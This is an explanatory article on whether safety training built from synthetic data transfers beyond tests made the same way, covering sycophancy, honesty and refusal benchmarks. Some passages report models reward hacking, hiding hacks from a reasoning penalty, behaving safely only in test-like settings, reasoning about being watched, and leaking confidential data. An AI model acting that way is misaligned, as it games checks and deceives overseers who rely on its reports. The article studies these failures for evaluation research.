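# When Safety Training and Safety Tests Are Built the Same Way: Does the Gain Transfer?

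## What does it mean for training and test items to share a recipe?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first stage uses vast amounts of text to produce a model that can continue almost any passage, and later stages shape how the model behaves toward users. Part of this later training targets safety traits, general dispositions such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests, or resistance to agreeing with whatever a user says. Training usually needs more suitable examples than exist, so developers create them, and they often build the test in the same way. A higher score on such a test may mean that the model has acquired the trait, or that it has learned patterns specific to examples made that way.

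In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) wanted to stop models from siding with mistaken users. They took 17 public datasets of labelled text and turned the labels into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or that it is not. A script put each claim into one fixed template. In the template, a professor of linguistics gives a name, an age and two famous universities, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks whether the model agrees. The model picks option (A) or (B), and the right choice depends only on whether the claim is true.

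Suppose a developer generates 100,000 of these prompts, shuffles them, trains on half and tests on the other half. (Wei and colleagues instead tested on separately built prompts.) Before training, the model often endorses the professor's errors. Afterwards it almost never does, even on claims that were not in the training half. Memorizing particular answers can't explain this, so the model has learned something general. But every test prompt still features a professor of linguistics with a stated opinion and two lettered options. The score would be the same whether the model had learned to judge claims independently of users' opinions or only to skip one sentence of this template.

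### The six parts of a recipe

A construction recipe is everything that produces a set of items, namely the source content, template, generating model, filter, answer format and grader. For the professor prompts, the source content is the 17 datasets and the template is the self-introduction with its question. A script with lists of names and universities serves as the generating model, though many newer recipes use a language model to write the items. To filter the items, Wei and colleagues removed the professor's opinion from each prompt, asked the model about the claim alone, and dropped every claim it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to stick to the right answer if it can't give that answer in the first place. The answer format is a choice between two letters, and the grader is a rule that compares the chosen letter with the key.

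Any of these parts can give the items features unrelated to the trait. For their honesty test, *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided prompts written by language models because stock names like "ABC Company" or "John Doe" can make a prompt look like a test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites work by Gringras in which switching the answer format between multiple-choice and open-ended changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points.

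How much the grader matters depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, which Wei and colleagues used, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, so the grader that assigns the reward is part of the training recipe. A grader can be a rule, a person or another language model working from written instructions. Model graders are cheap but imperfect. In a check on 150 examples, Ren and colleagues' automated pipeline agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. If the same model grader supplies both the training signal and the test score, its quirks affect both. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) guards against this by having Qwen 3 32B score the models trained on GPT-5 mini's verdicts and GPT-5 mini score the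 others.

A random split holds out items but changes none of the six parts, so the result is a same-recipe test. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how little such a split changes. They trained a classifier to tell two sets of prompts apart and reported its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt from one set above a random prompt from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.503 for a random split of their own safety training prompts, and between 0.964 and 0.998 when they compared the training prompts with three public benchmarks of harmful requests. The prompts therefore contain plenty of cues that could lead a model to behave differently on the benchmarks, though this doesn't prove that it will.

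*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, splits each benchmark's prompts roughly 60/40. It acknowledges that its headline figures therefore measure generalization within the suite, not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

### Why this is not contamination

Contamination, the more familiar benchmark problem, means that test items leak into training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim, from semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in other words. No single standard method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had found. A good enough filter could still delete both kinds, but it wouldn't help in the professor example, where the training data contains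 no duplicates of test items.

The line between sharing a recipe and contamination is not perfectly sharp. *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts samples from a common source on both sides of a split as one route by which test information reaches a model, alongside near-duplicates and repeated queries to the same evaluator. But the distinction matters in practice, as an experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues shows. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into random halves and fine-tuned the model Olmo 3 on exact copies of one half, with worked solutions. Accuracy on that half reached 87.9%. On the half the model had not trained on, it rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from what the two halves had in common rather than from having seen the actual items. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of detective stories, did not improve. Spiesberger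 and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe a related effect that occurs without any leak of test items. Developers legitimately use what they know about a test, such as its question format, when they choose training data. Across 56 models, those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones with equal training compute by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The advantage disappeared after all the models received the same task-specific fine-tuning.

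### Honesty, refusal and sycophancy

Honesty is saying what one believes. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They treat the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie as its belief. Accuracy is whether that belief is correct. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

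Refusal means declining to supply what a harmful request asks for. The grader instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count a response as a refusal even if it offers safer help, and as compliance if it expresses concern but still provides the material. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% complied in part. A yes-or-no grader has to count the partial responses as either refusal or compliance.

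*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy broadly as agreeing with users when agreement is not warranted. Many researchers extend the term to flattery and softened criticism. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable error and only one with subtle deference to a user's abilities.

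### What a same-recipe score estimates

The problem has a short formal statement. Let $D_r$ be the distribution of items that recipe $r$ produces, and let $s(\theta, x)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, of model $\theta$ on item $x$. The model's expected score on the recipe is

$$\mu_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\,[\,s(\theta, x)\,].$$

A same-recipe test draws $n$ fresh items from $D_r$ and averages the scores, which gives an estimate $\hat\mu_r$. The trait concerns something wider, an average over many recipes $q$ and over real use, with weights $w_q$ for how much each matters:

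$$T(\theta) = \sum_q w_q\, \mu_q(\theta).$$

The error in reading one as the other then has two pieces:

$$\hat\mu_r - T = (\hat\mu_r - \mu_r) + (\mu_r - T).$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a model whose true score on the recipe is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 items and 0.46 points with 10,000. The second bracket does not contain $n$, so making the test a hundred times longer gives a much more precise estimate of the score on this recipe but leaves the second bracket unchanged. The same holds for gains, since a gain is the score after training minus the score before.

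Nobody knows the weights $w_q$, so $T$ can't be looked up. For sycophancy, the weights are also in dispute. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. Still, any sensible choice of weights gives a single template a small share, so the same-recipe score is a poor substitute for $T$.

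In the worst case, the second bracket can be close to its maximum. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study classifiers trained on synthetic data when the generator doesn't cover some real cases. They prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be close to optimal on the synthetic data and close to the worst possible on the uncovered cases, and that no amount of synthetic data reveals the difference. They also built such a classifier for images of big cats and bears, with an error rate of at most 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones.

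To get this result, though, they had to deliberately add real pictures with inverted labels to the training set. When they trained 90 ordinary network designs on synthetic images alone, the synthetic and real error rates rose and fell together, with $r^2$ as high as 0.92 for one of the image generators. Image classifiers are quite different from chatbots, so neither figure carries over directly. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but finding the size of the gap in any given case requires measurement.

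### The transfer ratio

Measuring it takes an independent-recipe test, a test of the same trait whose items come from a different recipe. A simple summary is the transfer ratio:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on the independent-recipe test}}{\text{gain on the same-recipe test}}$$

This ratio is a convenient way to compare very different experiments, not an established statistic. In an invented example, training on the professor prompts raises a model's score on held-out professor prompts from 55 to 85, a gain of 30 points. On another team's test, in which users argue back in free-form conversation, the score rises from 60 to 66. The ratio is 6/30, or 0.2, so a fifth of the gain transferred to the test with a different recipe.

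The ratio can mislead because it ignores where each test's score started. If the second test had started at 94, the model could have gained at most 6 points, and the ratio could not have exceeded 0.2 however thoroughly the model had acquired the trait. Less extreme differences in baseline also distort the ratio, though less severely. A rise from 50 to 60 and a rise from 85 to 95 both count as ten points, but the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second removes two thirds.

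A ratio at the bottom of the scale can also be misleading. The MuSR experiment gives a gain of 21.3 points on the unseen half and −0.6 on TrueDetective, for a ratio of about −0.03. This may not show a failure to transfer, because TrueDetective might be too hard to register a modest improvement in reasoning. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before any fine-tuning, and random guessing earns about 24%. Spiesberger and colleagues treat the flat score as weak evidence.

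Small denominators are an even bigger problem for these ratios. In the same study, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half and by 11.7 on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, a ratio of 1.6. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 2.4 points but lowered it on HumanEval by 6.1, a ratio of −2.5. Each of those scores has a standard error between 3.4 and 3.9 points, so the gains on the unseen half, which are the denominators, are barely distinguishable from zero, and the ratios mean very little. A ratio is worth reporting only with the two gains, their baselines and their uncertainty.

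### The ladder of distance

A ratio also depends on how different the second test is. Papers often call any test beyond the training data out-of-distribution, which means only that its items come from a different source. It helps to say in which respect they differ. From nearest to farthest, with the professor prompts as the training set:

| Rung | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Only the particular items | Other claims from the same 17 datasets |
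| New topics | The source content | Claims about chemistry in the same template |
| New template | Wording and layout, often the answer format | A user mentions a false claim midway through a chat |
| New form of the trait | The behaviour under test | A user wants praise for a weak essay |
| New setting | The kind of work the model does | A coding agent with tools, whose user insists that a faulty fix is fine |
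| Real use | Everything, since nobody composed the items | Ordinary conversations with the public |

*AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether content complies with a written policy, is on the second rung. Its held-out set comes from 20 categories that the developers reserved before generating any data, but those categories went through the same construction stages as the training data. This is a stricter test than a random split, but the training and test items still share five of the six parts of the recipe.

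Wei and colleagues' results bear on the third rung. Sycophancy fell most on the two tests whose templates resembled the training template. It fell by a smaller but non-negligible amount on questions about philosophy and politics, whose template differed more. Those questions also differ in topic, so the comparison can't attribute the smaller drop to the template alone. Real tests often differ from training items in more than one way at once.

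For the fourth rung, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with separate benchmarks for abandoning a correct answer under pushback, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. A model's ranking can change greatly depending on which form is measured. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, the pushback benchmark, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the self-image benchmark.

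Tests near the top of the ladder are rarer. *ATBench* (2026) comes fairly close. It trained a model on 2,000 machine-generated records of AI agents at work to judge whether an agent had acted safely. The model's judgement improved both on items from the same generator and on R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent records. This is evidence that the model learned more than the generator's artifacts, although a model that recognises unsafe conduct in a record may not behave safely itself.

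A test on a higher rung is not always a better test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience on business tasks, describes a problem at each extreme. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an improvement may be mere reuse of a template. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent failed to learn, because there was nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which knowledge should carry over and what changes at test time. Tests of a safety trait should also specify what is meant to carry over. A model that resists the professor and then praises the weak essay has failed to transfer only if the trait the developer set out to train covers both situations.

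## How can a model pass held-out items without acquiring the trait?

Training strengthens any rule that gives the right answers on the training items. A rule that depends on the template, the mix of right answers or the grader also works on held-out items built the same way, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. A model can pick up a shortcut in the wording, change its default answer, fit the grader's preferences, or learn to recognise a type of test and behave well only on that type.

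### Shortcuts in the template or wording

Suppose a language model writes the claims for an anti-sycophancy dataset, and its false claims tend to contain words such as "always" and "proves" while its true ones contain "often" and "may". A model trained on this dataset could get most answers right by disagreeing with anything that sounds too confident. Confident wording would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer within one recipe but isn't part of the trait. Because the same language model wrote the held-out claims, the trained model could score as well on them as a model that checks each claim.

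Much of the evidence on shortcuts dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns natural language inference, a task for classifiers far smaller than today's chatbots. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done as intended without the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% of the test items right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

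The workers' writing habits left clues to the labels, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. Workers could quickly contradict a premise by negating it, so words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. They could also add a purpose to write something merely possible, and those hypotheses tended to be longer. Some of these habits may come from a single example in the workers' instructions, which turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". A random split leaves the effects of such an example in both the training and held-out data.

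Text written by language models also contains artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on hypotheses written by language models, and classifiers given only the hypothesis again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on sentences from other models than on the human-written SNLI. If language models share artifacts, a developer who generates a second test with a different model may reproduce the shortcut.

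Reading the items may not reveal the problem. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using software tools, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a separate fictional scenario, the model then leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs, up from 4.6%. Removing every harmful action from the records before training lowered the rate only to 24.6%, whereas training on records written as harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%. Something from the generating process apparently remained after filtering, though Dixit could not determine whether it was in the wording or the order of the actions. The leaking test used a single prompt, so the exact rates may not hold for other scenarios.

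Hiding the part of the item that the task depends on, as Gururangan and colleagues did, shows whether a shortcut exists, but testing whether a model uses it requires items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that classifiers labelled a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "the doctors and the lawyer slept" and the hypothesis "the lawyer slept", but the wrong one for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". In MultiNLI, a training set with more varied text than SNLI, 2,158 examples fitted the shortcut and only 261 went against it. Four classifiers with high MultiNLI scores were nearly perfect on the HANS items where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they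 mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%.

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a similar weakness in its original multiple-choice version. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja describe two rules for choosing an answer without knowing the question. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. The second is to pick the odd one out from those that remain, which is often the best guess. They estimate that the two rules together could reach 79.6% accuracy. A language model that applied them without seeing the questions reached about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

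*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark was designed for free-form answers, and that many of its reference answers are paraphrases of one another, written to cover what a model might say. This is harmless in a grader's reference list, but when the answers become multiple-choice options, the similarities between them can reveal which is correct. Their wording can also provide clues. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

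Deleting the items that a shortcut solves is unreliable because it can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue. They suggest balancing such features across the answers instead.

### Equal scores, different rules

Whether a model learns a shortcut can also depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same MultiNLI data. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard held-out items. On HANS items in which two people, such as a doctor and a lawyer, swap roles, their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

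D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They contrast this with cases in which a shortcut raises the held-out score. For instance, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, so a classifier that looks for ink can beat one that looks only at the skin, and training favours it. In an underspecified case, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so the held-out score gives no reason to prefer either. Small accidents, such as the random numbers that initialise training, then determine which one the model learns.

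To measure this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. The copies agreed about equally well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also repeated the HANS comparison with 100 copies of a larger BERT. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the copy with the best held-out score would have been little better than choosing at random.

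Safety training can also leave open which behavior the model learns. With the professor prompts, for example, a model earns the same score whether it judges the claim or skips the opinion. A developer can check for this by repeating the training with several random seeds. If the same-recipe scores agree closely across seeds but the independent-recipe scores vary widely, that is a sign of underspecification. A transfer ratio from a single run may partly reflect the seed used.

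### A shift in the default answer

A model can also improve on a one-sided test by giving the same answer more often. Imagine a sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong, and a model trained on items of the same kind:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees when the user is wrong | 40% | 100% |
| Agrees when the user is right | 95% | 0% |
| Accuracy over both halves | 67.5% | 50% |

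The developer tests only the first row and reports a gain of 60 points. But the model now disagrees with everybody. It has lost any ability it had to tell good claims from bad ones, and does no better than chance. Held-out items can't reveal this, because the user is wrong in those too.

Let $d_w$ be the share of cases in which the model disagrees when the user is wrong, and $d_r$ the share in which it disagrees when the user is right. With equal numbers of both, accuracy is

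$$A = \frac{d_w + (1 - d_r)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_w - d_r}{2}.$$

Only the difference between the two rates matters, and it falls from 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 before training to 1 − 1 = 0 afterwards. The one-sided test measures only $d_w$, which rises whether the model becomes more discerning or merely more contrary.

Real shifts would usually be less extreme and harder to notice. If the model ended up disagreeing with 80% of wrong users and agreeing with 60% of right ones, the reported score would rise by 40 points, but accuracy over both halves would rise by only 2.5 points. A test split equally between right and wrong users can still understate the damage in use. If only one user in ten is wrong, accuracy in the original example falls from 89.5% to 10%. A refusal test made up only of harmful requests has the same flaw as a test made up only of wrong users, since a model that refuses everything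 gets a perfect score.

Some tests are one-sided. Wei and colleagues, for example, tested their models on sums that were all false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. However, their training prompts included both true and false claims, and their smallest model always agreed.

Including both kinds of answer in the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can learn a separate default for each kind of item. In the HANS study, McCoy and colleagues also added examples built like HANS to the training data. The classifiers then did very well on HANS, but they might only have memorised its thirty types of sentence pair, so the researchers retrained BERT with some types left out. It got 0% right on one of the withheld types, passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow from the premise. The training data still contained many passives whose hypothesis did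 not follow, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "no". The balance therefore has to hold within each kind of item as well as overall. For example, a sycophancy dataset in which the wrong users are all insistent and the right ones all polite could teach a model to disagree with insistent people.

### Fitting the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn behavior that the grader rewards but the developer never intended. OpenAI once built a reward model, which scores responses during training, to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI used the outputs to fine-tune further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins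 excessively.

People noticed the goblins without a special test. A less conspicuous preference, such as for apologetic phrases in refusals or the word "honestly" in answers, could go unnoticed for much longer because it also raises the same-recipe score. Another grader with different preferences, or people reading a sample of responses, may catch it. It also helps to check outcomes that don't depend on how a response sounds, such as whether a program the model describes as finished runs.

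The problem is worse if the grader can see only signs of misconduct, because a model can then earn the reward by removing the signs. Google published an example in October 2026 along with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks (solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally also covered the reasoning the model writes before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as a reason why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

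Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in step with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the decline in hacking terms.

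A test that searched the reasoning for admissions of hacking would have shown a large improvement on fresh tasks. Google's researchers could tell there was no such improvement because they also examined the solutions. The run did not contribute to any released model, and the exact percentages depend on how Google identified hacks. Training a model against a lie detector carries a similar risk, since the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

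### Recognising the type of test

A model may also learn to show the desired behaviour only in certain contexts. Test scenarios often share features such as stock names, tidy formatting or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the training items have these features too, training rewards good behaviour where they appear and has much less influence on the model's behaviour elsewhere. The model can then pass every held-out item and still behave in ordinary use as it did before training.

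A model can pass held-out items without acquiring the trait even if it has no intention to deceive. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models trained on harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles learned to act safely in situations that resembled tests and unsafely in others. The researchers built this loophole into the training on purpose, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a rule, but not how often they do in normal development. More capable models can also reason explicitly about whether they are being watched. In reasoning that OpenAI published, a model considered whether anyone could see it break an instruction, then decided to comply.

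This mechanism is the hardest of the four to expose with an independent-recipe test. A new template and grader will usually remove a shortcut in the old wording, but the new items may still look like a test, and then the model behaves well on them too. In that case, a transfer ratio close to 1 would be misleading. A more informative comparison presents the same request twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary use, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Records of real use also help, if someone can judge from them what the model should have done.

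### An available shortcut may go unused

A shortcut in the data does not prove that a model relied on it. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier achieved 67% on SNLI without the premise, but models that read both sentences might have ignored the clues it used. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong, and ran three leading models on each part. The best model scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop supports this, although some of it may have arisen because the second part was harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is also far above the score expected from guessing among three answers, so the model must have learned a good deal that the clues can't explain.

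The evidence that models use the trick is even weaker for TruthfulQA. After seeing a draft of Turner and Kurzeja's critique, the benchmark's creators made a version with only two options per question, so that neither could be the odd one out. Models' scores on the two versions correlated closely, and the creators concluded that models probably don't exploit the trick when they answer without worked examples. But the scores could also correlate closely if the old format inflated every model's score by a similar amount. The result also may not apply to a model trained on TruthfulQA items, which would have every opportunity to learn the trick.

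Training on a template can also teach a model something that carries over to other sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-like examples, then tested it on another team's dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. These sentences used a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS, but the word-matching assumption fails on them too. The extra training helped modestly on long sentences and greatly on short ones. They suggest that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

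## Does training against sycophancy carry over to other kinds of deference?

It is easiest to check how far training on one template generalizes in the case of sycophancy, because researchers have separate tests for several forms of it. A model can adopt a user's mistaken claim, drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise weak work, or take the user's side in a quarrel. Training against one form of factual sycophancy can also reduce another, though the size of the effect varies widely with the method. There is much less evidence that it reduces sycophancy in praise or personal advice. Several interventions that reduce deference also make models worse at accepting corrections or at responding to a user's feelings.

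### The professor prompts

Wei and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 on versions of PaLM, a now-obsolete family of Google models. Later researchers still use their data as a baseline and have tested its effect on prompts built in other ways.

Their 17 datasets cover tasks such as detecting sentiment, paraphrase, topic and irony, and provide about 1.7 million labelled examples to turn into claims. They sampled 100,000 prompts and filtered out the claims that each model got wrong, so every model trained on a different subset. They mixed five parts of this data with one part ordinary instruction-following data and trained for 1,000 steps. Training the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, took about 20 minutes on 64 chips.

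One of their tests used Perez and colleagues' opinion questions about language-processing research, philosophy and politics. These have no correct answer, so the test measures how often the model's choice matches the user's view. Training lowered that rate by 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop was modest. In the smallest model, instruction tuning (the earlier stage that teaches a model to follow requests) had raised the rate by 26.0 points, and the new training reversed only 8.8 of them.

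The other test had 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, each endorsed by a professor of mathematics. Before training, all four models tended to side with the professor, although the three larger ones rejected nearly every sum when no user endorsed it. After training, those three were nearly perfect, but the smallest model agreed with every sum.

Wei and colleagues suspect that the filter did nothing for the smallest model, which judged the claims little better than chance, so most of the claims it got right may have been lucky guesses. Their 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically when they trained it without the filter. On the opinion questions, though, the smallest model's sycophancy fell by more than that of one larger model, so a developer who had only those questions would have counted its training as a success.

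Sycophancy fell most on the two tests closest to the training template, the sums and the questions about language-processing research. In the language-processing set, a user gives a name, a job and an opinion, and then asks whether the model agrees with a claim about that field. The training template has the same question in nearly the same words, with linguistics as the field. In the philosophy set, the model is instead asked for its view on a topic and can have five options to choose from. In the politics example, a conservative business owner from Dallas describes his life and values but never gives an opinion on the question itself, so a sycophantic model has to infer his opinion.

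The smaller gains on philosophy and politics are evidence that the models learned something that applies beyond the template. But Wei and colleagues reported no score on held-out professor prompts, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. All of their tests also used the training data's basic format, a single message with lettered options.

The best training settings also differed between the two tests. A mixture with 16% generated data was enough to change the larger models' answers on the sums, while sycophancy on the opinion questions kept falling as the share of generated data rose to 83% and beyond. Training past 1,000 steps made little difference to the sums but gradually made the models more sycophantic on the opinion questions. A developer who tuned the training on the sums alone could have chosen the wrong settings for the opinion questions.

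Near-perfect accuracy on the sums is also ambiguous because Wei and colleagues tested only false ones. In preliminary trials, the models could not reliably recognise true sums even without a user's opinion, perhaps because it is harder to confirm that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it isn't 2 million.

### Mistaken claims and pushback

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured transfer between two forms of factual sycophancy. In the first, the user's question includes a mistaken claim. In the second, pushback, the user objects after the model answers correctly. The researchers trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and ran the transfer tests on one of them, LLaMA2.

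Their method, SMART, trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers. A search procedure generates many lines of reasoning for each prompt and rewards each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer $Y^*$:

$$r_t = U_{t-1} - U_t, \qquad U_t = H(Y^* \mid s_0, z_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is the uncertainty left after step $t$, measured by the entropy $H$, $s_0$ is the conversation so far, and $z_t$ is the reasoning up to that step. These rewards then drive reinforcement learning. For comparison, Beigi and colleagues also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that in their setup rewarded only the final answer. The scores below are the percentage of LLaMA2's answers that were correct despite the user's influence.

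| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | GRPO | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Pushback | 12.4 | 36.6 | 51.6 |
| Pushback | Reworded pushback | not reported | 16.7 | 38.9 |
| Pushback | Mistaken claims | 6.8 | 14.2 | 35.2 |
| Mistaken claims | Mistaken claims | 6.8 | 28.0 | 48.4 |
| Mistaken claims | Pushback | 12.4 | 18.9 | 31.6 |
| Professor prompts | Mistaken claims | 6.8 | 17.3 | 24.5 |

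Training on pushback with SMART raised the score on pushback by 39.2 points and the score on mistaken claims by 28.4, a transfer ratio of about 0.7. In the other direction, the ratio is about 0.5. This uses a same-type gain of 41.6 points, the difference between the two scores Beigi and colleagues report, but they list the gain as 31.6, which would make the ratio 0.6. GRPO's ratio is about 0.3 in both directions. These ratios are approximate because the same-type and cross-type scores come from separate comparisons, but SMART's gains clearly carried over more than GRPO's.

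Slightly rewording the user's objection in the test removed much of the gain. When the objection changed from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", GRPO's score dropped by more than half, almost to the level of the untrained model on the original wording.

In the last row of the table, the form of sycophancy stays the same but the dataset changes. SMART did worse there (24.5) than when it trained on the other form (35.2), which suggests that a shared source can matter more than a shared form. GRPO showed the opposite pattern, so it's unclear from the table which matters more.

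Beigi and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kind of synthetic data that Wei and colleagues built. This raised LLaMA2's score on mistaken claims from 6.8 to 20.1 but lowered its score on pushback from 12.4 to 8.2.

### From false claims to praise and advice

Mistaken claims and pushback both concern facts, and praise may work differently inside a model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim although the model knows the answer, agreeing with a true claim, and flattering the user. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes and involves no training. For each behaviour $b$, they averaged the activity over responses that showed it, subtracted the average over responses that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference $w_b$ to the activity $h$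 at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_b$$

If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, steering one should change the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. Steering praise changed its rate by 9.3 points and the more affected of the other two by 0.4. The behaviours were less separable in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and the more affected of the other two by 7.9. They were also less separable in Qwen3-30B on harder questions about common misconceptions, though steering still mainly affected the intended behaviour.

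These results show that a model's agreement and praise can change independently, but training on one might still change both. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a steering direction built from mixed examples can shift several sycophantic behaviours at once. Their examples of praise were also artificial, because the researchers added the flattery to the responses, and they had no naturalistic benchmark of praise to test against.

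Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They collected 512 prompts on which a model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much its removal would change the loss $\ell$ on the sycophantic answer:

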